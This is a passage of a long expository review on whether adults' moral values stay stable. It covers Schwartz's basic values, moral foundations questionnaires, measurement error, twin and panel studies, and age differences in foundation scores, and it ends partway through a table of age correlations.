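# Whether moral values are fixed by adulthood, and how stable a person's moral profile is over life

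## What moral values are and what it would mean for them to be fixed

Moral values are the standards people use to judge conduct and decide what is worth aiming at. People recognise much the same values and differ mainly in how they rank them. One person may put the safety and traditions of the community first, while another puts the freedom to live as one likes first. Either may keep that ranking for decades or gradually change it. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have long disagreed about which is normal in adult life. One common view is that values form in adolescence and the early twenties and then hold for life, while the other is that adults keep revising them throughout life.

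To test either view, researchers need a questionnaire that they can give to the same people years apart. Much of the evidence comes from two families of questionnaire. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, built one to measure basic values, which are broad life goals such as security, achievement or benevolence. The other measures moral foundations, the kinds of concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity) that people bring to judgements of right and wrong. Schwartz's list includes goals outside morality, such as pleasure and success. Moral foundations cover only morality and divide it differently, so a finding about one set may not apply to the other.

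### Basic values and their circle

Schwartz's *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, differ in importance and guide people's lives. Their breadth separates values, such as security, from attitudes, such as opposition to one war, which concern a particular action, object or policy. Schwartz derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive. Conformity, for instance, comes from the needs for coordination and group survival, because people who never restrained an impulse could not deal smoothly with one another or keep a group together.

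| Value | Goal | Larger grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | Conservation |
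| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
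| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

The table lists the values in the order they take on Schwartz's circle, where self-direction, at the bottom of the table, sits next to universalism, at the top. Neighbouring values have compatible goals, which a person can often pursue with the same action. Personal success tends to raise one's standing over others, for example, so achievement lies beside power. Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing success leaves less time for people who need help, which sets achievement against benevolence, and a taste for novelty conflicts with keeping old customs. Two oppositions summarise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure in samples from 67 nations. People in those samples could differ a great deal in which values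 they ranked high, but the pattern of compatible and conflicting goals was the same.

Schwartz's surveys measure values without showing respondents the circle. The version used in the European Social Survey, which covers many countries, has 21 short portraits of people, and respondents mark on a six-point scale how much each person resembles them. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, gives this example for hedonism: "It is important to her to have a good time." His older survey instead lists 57 abstract terms, such as "equality" or "wealth", which respondents rate from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The portraits are easier to answer, because people may recognise themselves in a description without ever having put their values into words.

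Researchers usually convert the ratings into priorities, meaning the importance of each value relative to the same person's other values, because behaviour depends on trade-offs between them. If someone comes to rank security higher, at least one other value must rank lower, even if all of that person's raw ratings went up.

### Moral foundations and how researchers measure them

Moral foundations theory began as an attempt to explain why people disagree so strongly about morality, even within one society, while the same few themes recur across cultures. In 2004 Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph reviewed work in evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and proposed five foundations on which cultures build their moralities. Care concerns harm and suffering, fairness concerns cheating and unjust treatment, loyalty concerns betrayal of the group, authority concerns respect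 for rank and order, and purity concerns degradation and disgust. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues sort the five into two clusters. They call care and fairness individualizing because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity binding because they hold groups together.

The list of foundations was always provisional and open to additions. To count as a foundation, a concern should come up often when people judge others, trigger an immediate feeling and be widespread across cultures. There should also be some evidence that people are born prepared for it, and a worked-out evolutionary explanation for it. Five concerns seemed to meet these criteria best.

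Graham, Haidt and Nosek tried several ways of measuring the five foundations in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) followed in 2011. It has 30 items in two parts. In one part, people rate how relevant considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. For example, "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others" counts towards fairness. In the other, they agree or disagree with moral statements, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed", which counts towards purity. A person's moral profile is the pattern of their scores across the foundations. Raw MFQ scores involve no trade-off between foundations, so a person can score high or low on all five.

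The MFQ has several faults, which its developers acknowledge. Items for the same foundation often correlate too weakly to meet the usual standard of .70 for internal consistency, especially in diverse samples and outside the West. A five-factor model fits the answers better than a two-factor or one-factor model, but its fit still falls short of conventional thresholds. A study of a shortened version in 27 countries also found that people in different places respond to the items differently, which makes comparing scores between countries risky. For research on change over time, the weak internal consistency is the most troublesome fault, because random error in the scores can be mistaken for real change.

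Critics also disputed the theory's treatment of fairness. Some objected that it had left out concern for equality, while others argued that people also care about proportionality, meaning rewards and punishments that match effort, merit or guilt. In 2023 Atari and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, based on data from 25 populations, in which equality and proportionality are separate foundations. They stress that the two are not ends of one scale. A person may want hard work to be rewarded and also want inequality to fall. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions*, which used the MFQ-2, describes 36 items with five answer options each. The split also matters for studying change in adulthood, because on the older questionnaire a person who moved from caring about equal shares to caring about desert might appear to have lost interest in fairness.

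### The claim that values settle early

In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), which shaped much later work, the psychologist Milton Rokeach defined a value as an enduring belief that some ways of acting or some ends are preferable to others. This definition doesn't show that people's values do endure, but the political scientist Ronald Inglehart offered a reason why they might. He found that older people in much of the world gave more weight to economic and physical security, which he called materialist values, while younger people gave more weight to self-expression and quality of life. According to Schwartz, Inglehart argued that people form their values in adolescence and change them little afterwards, so those who grew up in want or danger go on prizing security even if they later become comfortable. On this account, generations keep the values they formed when young, and a society's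 values shift mainly as older generations die and younger ones replace them. Inglehart and Christian Welzel later called the period when values form the "formative years".

In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin tested two hypotheses about how openness to attitude change varies with age. On the impressionable-years hypothesis, people are very open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, but that openness then drops steeply and stays low for the rest of life. On the increasing-persistence hypothesis, people grow gradually more resistant as they age. Krosnick and Alwin used three sets of American election surveys, conducted between 1956 and 1980, that interviewed the same respondents more than once. Attitudes were least stable among people aged 18 to 25 and more stable at later ages, which favours the impressionable-years hypothesis. The usual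 explanation is that young adults first experience politics directly in those years, when they vote for the first time, start full-time work or join the army, and have to form opinions on many issues at once.

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) say that the general assumption that adult values are stable comes from these two lines of work. They consider the direct evidence for it scarce and largely inconclusive, mainly because few studies had followed people's values for more than a few years.

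An opposing view is that people remain at least somewhat open to change throughout their lives. Adults become parents, emigrate, fall ill, and lose partners and friends, and there is no obvious reason why these events would leave their priorities unchanged. Schwartz accepts that youth matters, but also thinks that people adapt their values to their circumstances, giving more importance to what they can readily attain and less to what is out of reach. For example, people whose jobs give them freedom of choice come to value self-direction more and conformity less. He treats security and power as exceptions, because people want them more when they lack them. A middle position, the life-stages hypothesis, holds that people are open to change in youth, settled in middle age, and open again in old age, when their social circles shrink and their roles change again.

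If a 22-year-old's opinions change more than a 50-year-old's in the voter studies, the younger person may be easier to change or may have been exposed to more influences. Visser and Krosnick, in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle* (1998), addressed this problem by presenting people of all ages with the same challenge to their opinions. In one of their studies, interviewers telephoned 1,511 American adults, described an invented war between two countries, and asked whether the United States should intervene. They then asked whether respondents would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46 percent said they would. Willingness fell with age. It appeared to rise slightly among the oldest, but the rise was only marginally significant on a lenient one-tailed test. From three such studies together, Visser and Krosnick concluded that people are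 easier to change in early and late adulthood than in the middle. This counts against the claim in the impressionable-years hypothesis that resistance stays high to the end of life, which is notable because Krosnick and another researcher had found support for the hypothesis nine years earlier.

It is less clear how much any of this bears on values. Saying that one would rethink an imaginary war is very different from changing how much one cares about other people's welfare. Values might well be firmer than attitudes, because they are more abstract and a single piece of news rarely contradicts them. But a telephone interview could also miss a slow change in priorities. Better evidence has to come from panel studies, which measure the same people at two or more times. Researchers have done this with Australian twins for moral foundations and with German and Dutch adults for basic values.

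### Four meanings of "fixed"

Even with a good panel, researchers can't answer "are values fixed?" until they specify what "fixed" means. It can mean that people keep their position relative to others (rank-order stability), that the group's average stays the same (no mean-level change), that each person keeps the same ordering of their own values (profile stability), or that no individual changes at all. Values can be fully stable in one of these senses and not at all stable in another. The following table shows invented scores, from 0 to 5, for five people at ages 25 and 45.

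| Person | Loyalty at 25 | Loyalty at 45 | Care at 25 | Care at 45 | Higher score at 25, then at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Care, care |
| Ben | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | Care, loyalty |
| Carla | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 | Care, loyalty |
| David | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | Care, loyalty |
| Eva | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Care, care |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | |

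Everyone's loyalty score has risen by exactly one point, so David is still highest, Anna is still lowest, and the correlation between the scores at 25 and at 45 is 1. Judged by rank order, loyalty is perfectly fixed. But the average has risen from 2.0 to 3.0, and a reader who saw only the averages would conclude that these people had become much more devoted to their group.

Care shows the reverse. The average is 3.5 at both ages, but Anna has risen by two points and the other four have each fallen by half a point. The correlation is exactly 0, so a person's score at 25 does not help predict their score at 45. Visser and Krosnick warn that studies tracking only the averages of age groups can miss such changes, since changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

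Stability can also mean that each person keeps their values in the same order. At 25 all five put care above loyalty. By 45 Ben, Carla and David put loyalty above care, although none of them has risen past anyone else in the group on loyalty. To make the same comparison with Schwartz's ten values, the researcher correlates each person's ten scores at 25 with that person's ten scores at 45.

In the strictest sense, moral values are fixed only if no individual changes, and all five people changed on both concerns. Even a perfect correlation and a steady average together would not show that no one had changed. If people above the average rose and people below it fell in proportion to their distance from it, the correlation would be 1 and the average would stay the same, but nearly everyone would have become more extreme.

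Real data show the same thing, though less neatly. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* compared the traits of medical students in their first and sixth years. Average openness fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, but the correlation between the two measurements was only .62, so many students had changed rank or had answered unreliably. Average agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, a large shift. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* followed people through two and a half years of college. It found no change in average trait scores, but correlations between the later measurements were higher than those between the earlier ones.

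The distinction also separates two hypotheses that scholars tend to cite together. Inglehart's hypothesis requires a generation's average values to persist, because it explains the gap between old and young by what each generation experienced in its teens. Krosnick and Alwin measured something closer to rank order, which is how well people's earlier answers predict their later ones. If everyone grew more traditional with age at the same pace, that would count against Inglehart's explanation without changing Krosnick and Alwin's results.

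### What measurement error does to a correlation

People do not answer questionnaires with perfect consistency. They misread an item, or tick "agree" on a day when they might have ticked "strongly agree". Random error of this kind lowers the correlation between two measurements even when nobody has changed. The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that is not measurement error:

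observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

Suppose that the true correlation between people's values at 25 and at 45 is .90, and that the questionnaire's reliability was .70 at 25 and .60 at 45. The observed correlation will be about the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which is .90 × √(.70 × .60), or .58. A researcher who took .58 at face value would conclude that people had changed rank a good deal over the twenty years, when they had changed little.

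Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The estimate depends heavily on the reliabilities they assume. If these are .70 and .60, an observed correlation of .58 implies a true correlation of about .90. If reliability is .80 on both occasions, it implies only about .73. Two people could therefore look at the same data and disagree about whether adults keep their values, purely because they disagree about how noisy the questionnaire is.

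This is a practical worry for basic values. Schwartz reports an average internal consistency of .57 for the ten values in the 21-item version, ranging from .41 to .70. If .57 were the reliability on both occasions, people whose values never changed would still produce a correlation of only .57. For his newest questionnaire, which has 57 items, the figure is .77. But internal consistency is an imperfect guide to reliability. It measures how well the items for a value agree with one another, and two items that cover different sides of a broad value can agree weakly even though each person answers both the same way every time. In that case, correcting for unreliability makes values look more stable than they are. The formula also assumes that the errors on the two occasions are unrelated. Someone who misunderstands an item the same way both times, or always ticks the top of the scale, pushes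 the observed correlation up.

When the reliability of people's answers differs between age groups, stability can appear to change with age even if it doesn't. Krosnick and Alwin found that attitudes seemed to become less stable again among their oldest respondents, as the life-stages hypothesis predicts, but those respondents' less reliable answers accounted for the entire drop.

Noise affects averages less, because random errors tend to cancel out in a large group. But researchers often express a change in standard deviations, and noise inflates the standard deviation, which makes the change look smaller. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) correct for this by dividing each estimate by the square root of the scale's internal consistency.

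### Why age is hard to isolate

Most surveys question each person only once. If 65-year-olds in a 2020 survey rank tradition higher than 25-year-olds do, the reason could be that they have lived forty years longer. It could also be that they were born in 1955 rather than 1995 and grew up in a poorer and more religious society. A difference that comes from when people were born, rather than how old they are, is called a cohort effect. Because people of the same age in a single survey were born in almost the same year, their answers can't show whether people come to value tradition more as they get older or whether the 1955 generation had valued it highly since its teens.

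Theory does little to separate the effects of ageing from those of generation, because the rival explanations make similar predictions. Schwartz gives three reasons why people should care more about security, tradition and conformity: they grew up with less security (the cohort explanation), they find novelty and risk harder to cope with as their strength and memory decline (physical ageing), or they are in middle age and have a family and a position to preserve (life stages). All three also predict that older people will care less about stimulation and hedonism. Surveys do show that older people are more conservative in this sense, but that result fits all three explanations. Smallenbroek and colleagues point out that psychologists have tended to attribute it to ageing, and political scientists to generational differences.

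A panel study removes part of the problem. Each participant's birth year stays the same, so a change within a person cannot be a cohort effect. But participants age while the world around them changes. Someone born in 1975 was 25 in 2000 and 45 in 2020, and lived through two decades of events that affected people of every age. Changes caused by such events are called period effects. Researchers can detect sudden period effects if a panel includes several generations. When 30-year-olds and 70-year-olds shift suddenly in the same direction in the same year, the cause is probably something that happened that year.

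With steady trends, it is harder to separate the effects of age, the current year and the year of birth, because age equals the current year minus the year of birth. Suppose that concern for tradition rises by 0.02 points a year in everyone, and that people of the same age give the same answers whenever they were born. The natural explanation is that ageing adds 0.02 points a year. Another is that age has no effect, changing times add 0.02 points a year for everybody, and each successive birth year starts out 0.02 points lower. Both explanations, and any mixture of them, predict the same score for every person in every year, so more data cannot decide between them. The second is less plausible because it requires two trends to cancel exactly, but that judgement rests on assumptions about the world rather than on the scores.

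Researchers therefore have to bring in an assumption from outside the data. Wright and colleagues assume that age has smooth, long-run effects, and that particular years and generations cause only separate ups and downs around that trend. The assumption is reasonable and they state it openly, but if a society had drifted slowly in one direction for forty years, their model would count some of the drift as ageing.

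### Personality as a yardstick

We can judge whether a correlation of, say, .65 between two measurements of people's values is high or low by comparing it with the correlations for personality traits such as extraversion or conscientiousness, which psychologists have measured repeatedly in far more people. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, gathered 3,217 correlations between repeated measurements of traits from 152 studies and adjusted them all to an interval of 6.7 years. The average correlation rose from .31 in childhood to .54 in the college years and .64 at age 30, and levelled off at about .74 between ages 50 and 70. By these figures, personality traits keep becoming more stable until well into middle age.

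Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), in *Personality Stability and Change*, repeated the analysis with studies published since 2005, covering 178,503 people for rank order. They found a much earlier plateau, with little evidence that stability increases after age 25. This doesn't show that personality is fixed by the mid-twenties, because people may still be changing rank at a rate that no longer slows, and many do even at a correlation of .74. Average scores also shifted towards greater maturity in data from 242,542 people, and emotional stability in particular rose consistently across the lifespan.

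If a panel study found that adults' moral values are about as stable as their personalities, that would be weaker evidence that values are fixed than it sounds, because personality changes more than people tend to think. Wright and colleagues asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and they rated the main personality traits as changing less than almost everything else on the list. But in eight long-running panels from four countries, with 166,971 participants, average scores on those traits changed about as much over the lifespan as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem did, and in many comparisons more.

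## Moral foundations measured twice in the same people

People's scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire hold fairly steady over a few weeks. In *Mapping the Moral Domain* (2011), the paper that validated the questionnaire, Graham and colleagues gave it to 123 students twice, about 37 days apart. For each foundation, the correlation between the two sets of scores was roughly .7 or .8.

Few people rethink their morality in five weeks, so these figures mostly measure how consistently the students answered. They are also a baseline for longer studies. A correlation of .7 after ten years would mean that people had barely changed rank, because the correlation is only slightly higher after five weeks.

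### The Australian twin study

Smith, Alford, Hibbing and colleagues (2017) left a much longer gap between measurements in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*. Many researchers had come to use moral foundations theory to explain political ideology, and the team was more interested in whether it can do so than in ageing. They argued that if political attitudes grow out of innate moral foundations, a person's foundations should be fairly stable, changes in political orientation should follow changes in the foundations, and the differences between people should be partly genetic. They tested all three predictions in a sample of Australian twins.

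The twins first answered moral questions around 2008, and 370 of them answered again 18 to 24 months later. The correlation between the first and second scores, averaged over the five foundations, was .33. For a 23-item measure of political ideology, it was .72. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of .33 means that about 61 percent of the people who start in the upper half on a foundation such as loyalty will be in the upper half again the second time, compared with 50 percent by chance and 76 percent with a correlation of .72.

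For the second prediction, Smith and colleagues used cross-lagged models, which predict each person's later score on a foundation and later ideology from their earlier measurements of both. If foundations drive ideology, people who cared unusually much about authority for someone of their politics in 2008 should have moved to the right by 2010. The researchers found little evidence of this. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith returned to the direction of influence in 2019. After allowing for random error in the answers, the models estimated the stability of the foundations at about .5, which is higher than the raw .33 but still low.

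However, the models fit the data poorly. Their comparative fit index was only about .55 to .58, and researchers usually want at least .90. On this index, a perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than treating all the answers as unrelated scores close to 0. Part of the problem may be the questionnaire. *Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) tested existing models of its structure and confirmed that they fit poorly. Even so, a model with a fit of .55 gets much of the pattern of answers wrong, so its estimates deserve little trust on their own.

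The third test relied on the difference between identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home at the same time. If identical twins resemble each other more in their concern for authority than fraternal twins do, genes are therefore a likely reason. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, and in the simplest version of the method it is twice the gap between the two correlations:

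heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose identical twins correlate at .40 and fraternal twins at .25. Heritability is then .30. The remaining .10 of the resemblance between identical twins is attributed to a shared upbringing. The other .60 of the variation comes from experiences the twins do not share and from measurement error. Smith and colleagues found no statistically significant heritability for the moral foundations, so on their analysis the theory failed all three tests.

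### Haidt's objection to the first wave

Haidt, one of the theory's founders, reviewed an earlier version of the paper for a different journal in 2014. He published that review in *Are moral foundations heritable? Probably* (2016) when the article came out. He thought that the paper summarised the theory fairly and that its design suited the questions, but he argued that the researchers had barely measured moral foundations in the first wave. They had asked only two questions per foundation, ten in all, while the standard questionnaire has six per foundation. In the second wave they used a 20-item version with four per foundation. Haidt compared this to asking his eight-year-old son to draw one mountain, photographing another, and repeating both two years later. The mountain in the drawings would seem to have changed much more than the one in the photographs. He thought nothing could be concluded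 about the stability of moral foundations from such data.

Haidt used a 2008 dataset to show how much a two-item scale loses. It covered 28,596 people, most of them American, who had answered all 40 questions from which he and his colleagues later selected the standard 30. He scored their answers in three ways. The table gives the internal consistency of each scale, followed by its average correlation with political ideology, ignoring the sign.

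| | Six items | Four items | The two items from the first wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .71 | .68 | .50 |
| Fairness | .69 | .72 | .47 |
| Loyalty | .70 | .60 | .50 |
| Authority | .75 | .73 | .50 |
| Purity | .85 | .81 | .69 |
| Average consistency | .74 | .71 | .53 |
| Average correlation with ideology | .45 | .40 | .29 |

Cutting a scale from six items to four lowers its reliability slightly, but cutting it from four to two lowers it a lot. A two-item scale would make moral foundations look less stable than ideology, and less closely tied to it, even if they were not. Haidt added that three of the ten questions were among the worst of the original 40. He and his colleagues had left them out of the standard questionnaire because they lowered its reliability or did not improve it.

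The weak questions may have mattered less than he suggests. By a standard formula, doubling the length of a scale with reliability r raises its reliability to 2r/(1 + r). A two-item scale with a reliability of .53 should therefore reach about .69 with four items of the same quality, close to the .71 average of Haidt's four-item scales. By this measure, the ten questions were about as good as those in the longer version, and the main problem was that there were too few.

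Haidt also objected that all ten questions were relevance ratings, with no moral statements to agree or disagree with. In his experience, less educated respondents struggle to rate relevance, and some people rate every consideration as highly relevant while others keep to the middle of the scale. In a nationally representative American survey, the relevance questions for all five foundations combined had an internal consistency of .89, against .70 for the agree-or-disagree questions. Answers about five different concerns should not be this consistent unless many people tend to give high or low ratings regardless of the concern.

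This would explain why Smith and colleagues found fairly good reliabilities for scales of only two items. It does not explain their low retest correlation, because a habit of giving high ratings probably lasts for two years and would have raised that correlation.

### Random numbers as a test of the short scales

Smith and colleagues compared their two-item scales with the four-item scales for the same foundations, using a larger dataset that contained the 20-item questionnaire. The scores correlated between .73 and .88, and the researchers took this as evidence that the short scales captured most of what the longer ones measure.

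Haidt pointed out that each four-item score included both items from the two-item score, so the two scores would correlate even if the answers were random. He filled four columns with 1,000 random digits each, from 1 to 6, and correlated the average of the first two columns with the average of all four. The correlation was .744, slightly higher than the lowest figure in the researchers' defence.

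His objection is sound. In theory, random numbers would give a correlation of .71 (the square root of one half), so he happened to draw a slightly high value, but his argument still holds. The upper end of the researchers' range is not much more reassuring. If four items correlate just enough to give any two of them a reliability of .53, a two-item score will correlate at about .88 with the four-item score that contains it, so a correlation of .88 is what one would expect from the noisy scale Haidt describes.

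### How much of the change was noise

That the first wave was noisy does not show that moral foundations are stable. The formula for measurement error gives a rough idea of how much of the apparent change it could account for. With Haidt's average reliabilities of .532 for the first wave and .706 for the second, the estimated true correlation is:

.33 ÷ √(.532 × .706) ≈ .54

This is close to the estimates of about .5 from the cross-lagged models, which allowed for error in a different way. It is still far below the .72 for ideology, which would also rise if corrected for error.

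The same formula shows that if the second wave's reliability was .706, the first wave's would have to be about .30 for moral foundations to be as stable as ideology, with a true correlation of .72, and about .15 for the true correlation to reach 1. Haidt's own estimate is well above both. His claim that nothing can be concluded about stability is therefore too strong, unless the questions were much less reliable among the twins than among his own respondents.

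The measures may have been somewhat less reliable among the twins. The reliabilities come from visitors to Haidt's research website, and he believes that the Australian twins were closer to the general public. If the first wave's reliability was .40 among the twins, the corrected correlation rises to .62. The formula also assumes that both waves measured the same thing, which may not be true. The 20-item questionnaire mixes relevance questions with agree-or-disagree questions. Haidt and his colleagues suspect that the relevance questions capture people's theories about their own morality, while the agree-or-disagree questions capture the judgements they actually make. If so, some of the twins may have seemed to change only because the second wave asked them something different.

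A true correlation between .5 and the mid .6s fits this evidence reasonably well, though it could be higher. That is low compared with personality traits. Roberts and DelVecchio found an average correlation of .64 for traits at age 30 over nearly seven years, without correcting for measurement error, which would have raised the figure. This one study therefore suggests that people's standing on moral foundations is less stable than their standing on extraversion or conscientiousness, but the study is weak and much of the gap may come from the questionnaire.

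Even an exact correlation over two years would not show how stable moral concerns are over decades. A true correlation of .54 over 21 months, for example, could arise in at least two ways. People's changes might accumulate from one period to the next, in which case the correlation over twenty years would be .54 raised to about the eleventh power, which is practically zero. Or people might have a settled level of concern for authority, say, and spend some months above it and others below, in which case the correlation would drop to .54 within two years and then stay there for life. Two measurements cannot distinguish these possibilities, but a third, taken another 21 months later, could. The correlation between the first and third waves would be about .29 in the first case and still .54 in the second.

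Haidt also questioned what the scores mean. He conceded that many of the questionnaire's items measure judgements and attitudes that people build on their foundations, rather than the foundations themselves. On this account, people's moral and political identities can change while their foundations stay the same. He also argued that small changes in foundations should not be expected to show up in ideology, because political identity is part of how people present themselves to others and they do not readily give it up. Someone might become more compassionate after travelling in a poor country and still vote as before.

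This protects the theory, but if the questionnaire does not measure the foundations, a high retest correlation would not show that they are stable either. Anyone who wants to know whether adults keep the values they had in their twenties is asking about the judgements and attitudes people actually hold, which the questionnaire does measure.

### Whether moral foundations are heritable

Measurement error also weakens the twin results. Random errors in one twin's answers are unrelated to those in the other's, so they lower the correlations for both identical and fraternal twins and narrow the gap between the two correlations. With a reliability of .53, a true heritability of 40 percent would appear as about 21 percent, and a study needs many twins to distinguish that from zero.

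In *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?*, Smith and Hatemi (2020), two of the original researchers, reanalysed the data in a way that deliberately favoured heritability. They ignored the division into five foundations and the differences between men and women. They also dropped every item on which fraternal twins resembled each other at least as much as identical twins did, which guarantees some heritability. Even then, genetic influence accounted for at best 12 to 14 percent of the differences between people with the 10-item questionnaire and 23 to 24 percent with the 20-item one. Models without genetic influence fitted the answers just as well.

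The heritability estimate nearly doubled with a longer questionnaire, as Haidt would have expected. But 24 percent is low for an analysis that so strongly favoured finding an effect, since twin studies of personality usually find 40 to 50 percent. In the same article, Smith and Hatemi found consistent and significant heritability in people's judgements of moral dilemmas. They were therefore criticising the moral foundations questionnaires, not denying that genes influence moral judgement.

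Zakharin and Bates (2022), in *Testing heritability of moral foundations*, found much higher heritability using different twins and a different analysis. They combined two twin studies with 2,020 participants in total. They predicted that the foundations are heritable, that each has its own genetic influences, and that the individualizing and binding clusters are also heritable. The first study supported the first and third predictions. In the full analysis, the individualizing cluster was 49 percent heritable and the binding cluster was 66 percent heritable. A general tendency to rate all moral concerns highly, modeled as a separate factor, was 40 percent heritable.

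Some of the difference from the Australian results comes from the method. Zakharin and Bates used a common pathway model, which estimates what several foundations have in common, such as the concern for the group that loyalty, authority and purity share, and how heritable that common part is. This excludes most of the random error in each scale. The 66 percent is therefore the heritability of an estimated underlying concern for the group, and people's raw questionnaire scores are bound to be less heritable.

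*Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (2021) compared the moral foundations with Schwartz's basic values, using answers from 555 pairs of twins and ratings by people who knew the participants. Many of the genetic influences on the binding foundations also affected how much people valued conservation, Schwartz's grouping of security, conformity and tradition, though each had genetic influences of its own. The individualizing foundations were genetically linked to self-transcendence, even though the two sets of scores differed in structure. These overlaps would be hard to explain if the moral foundations had no genetic component.

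Twin estimates of heritability may still be too high. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* compares them with estimates made directly from people's DNA, which are almost always lower. For height, the article gives 70 to 80 percent from twins and 45 percent from DNA. For behavioural problems, it gives 58 percent from twins and 6 percent from DNA. Geneticists disagree about why. DNA studies can miss genetic effects, but twin studies can exaggerate them, for instance if parents and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. Genes probably contribute something to the moral foundations, and the short Australian questionnaire was probably poorly suited to detecting it.

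Whatever the right figure, heritability is weak evidence about how much moral values change in adulthood. A person's first language is hardly heritable, since children learn whatever the people around them speak, yet almost nobody loses it in middle age. Body weight is strongly heritable, but many people gain a lot of weight between 25 and 45. Genes stay the same for life, so they may keep pulling a person back towards the same level of concern for purity or fairness, but only repeated measurements of the same people can show how strong that pull is.

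### Better questionnaires, shorter gaps

Later researchers have used better questionnaires than the ten questions the twins answered, but they have not waited longer between measurements. When Zakharin and Bates validated the MFQ-2 in 2023, they recontacted people after seven months. That is long enough to test whether people answer the new questions consistently, but it is a very small part of an adult life.

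In *The Advent of the COVID-19 Epidemic Did Not Affect Americans' Endorsement of Moral Foundations*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) tested whether a large event, the pandemic, would change people's average scores over a similar interval. They had given versions of the MFQ to Americans online in late 2019 and early 2020, for unrelated reasons. When the virus spread, they invited the same people back, and 237 of them answered again between March and May 2020. There was good reason to expect a change, because according to the theory, concern for purity evolved as a defence against infection, and earlier work had found that people in societies with more disease rely more on the binding foundations.

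No such change appeared. Across all participants, no foundation's average moved by more than 0.04 standard deviations. Most of them had answered only a few of the questions, but the results were much the same for the 73 people who took the full questionnaire in September 2019 and again in mid-March 2020. Their largest shift was a fall of 0.09 standard deviations in fairness. The people who felt most threatened by the virus did not shift consistently towards the binding foundations either. Vartanova and colleagues calculate that purity could have risen by at most about 0.1 points on its scale from 0 to 5.

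These results are evidence against the idea that a frightening event changes what a whole population cares about, at least in its first weeks. They can't show much about later change, because the 73 people with the best data answered for the second time when the pandemic had only just reached most of the United States. The steady averages also can't confirm or refute the low correlation among the Australian twins, because that correlation concerned people's rank within the group, which can change while the average stays the same.

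Nobody seems to have published a panel study that follows adults for five or ten years with a full moral foundations questionnaire and reports how well they keep their rank relative to one another. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* cites a large average correlation of .21 between age and foundation scores in New Zealand, along with similar results from other countries. But that correlation comes from comparing people of different ages, not from following the same people over time. Most of what researchers know about moral foundations between ages 25 and 65 comes from comparisons of this kind.

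## Moral foundations in younger and older adults

In surveys that question each person once, older adults score slightly higher than younger adults on most moral foundations. *Age and Moral Foundations* (Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón, 2021) pooled 239 samples from 122 studies, covering 492,298 people. For the five foundations of the original MFQ, the average correlations with age were between .04 and .08. At a correlation of .06, age accounts for less than half a percent of the differences between people's scores.

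Researchers disagree about how to interpret such small figures. Castilla-Estévez and Blázquez-Rincón call them null or not relevant and conclude that people's moral outlook is quite stable over the lifespan. In *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026), Zakharin and Bates describe the same figures as a small but consistent rise, which adds up over a lifetime.

A correlation with age also depends on how much ages vary in the sample. Suppose scores rise by 0.01 standard deviations with each year of age. The correlation will be .02 among students whose ages have a standard deviation of two years, but .16 in a national sample with a standard deviation of sixteen years. Any student samples in the pool therefore lower the average correlation. Correlations were stronger in two large surveys of adults, in Sweden (2,282 people) and New Zealand (3,635 people). The New Zealand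 data come from *Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation Predict Different Moral Signatures* (2014).

| Correlation with age | Pooled samples | Sweden | New Zealand | MFQ-2 developers | US, 2026 | UK, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .08 | .13 | .05 | .09 | .05 | −.04 |
| Fairness (MFQ) or equality (MFQ-2) | .06 | .07 | .15 | −.08 | −.15 | −.09 |
| Proportionality | | | | .04 | .12 | .01 |
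| Loyalty | .04 | .18 | .26 | .11 | .28 | .18 |
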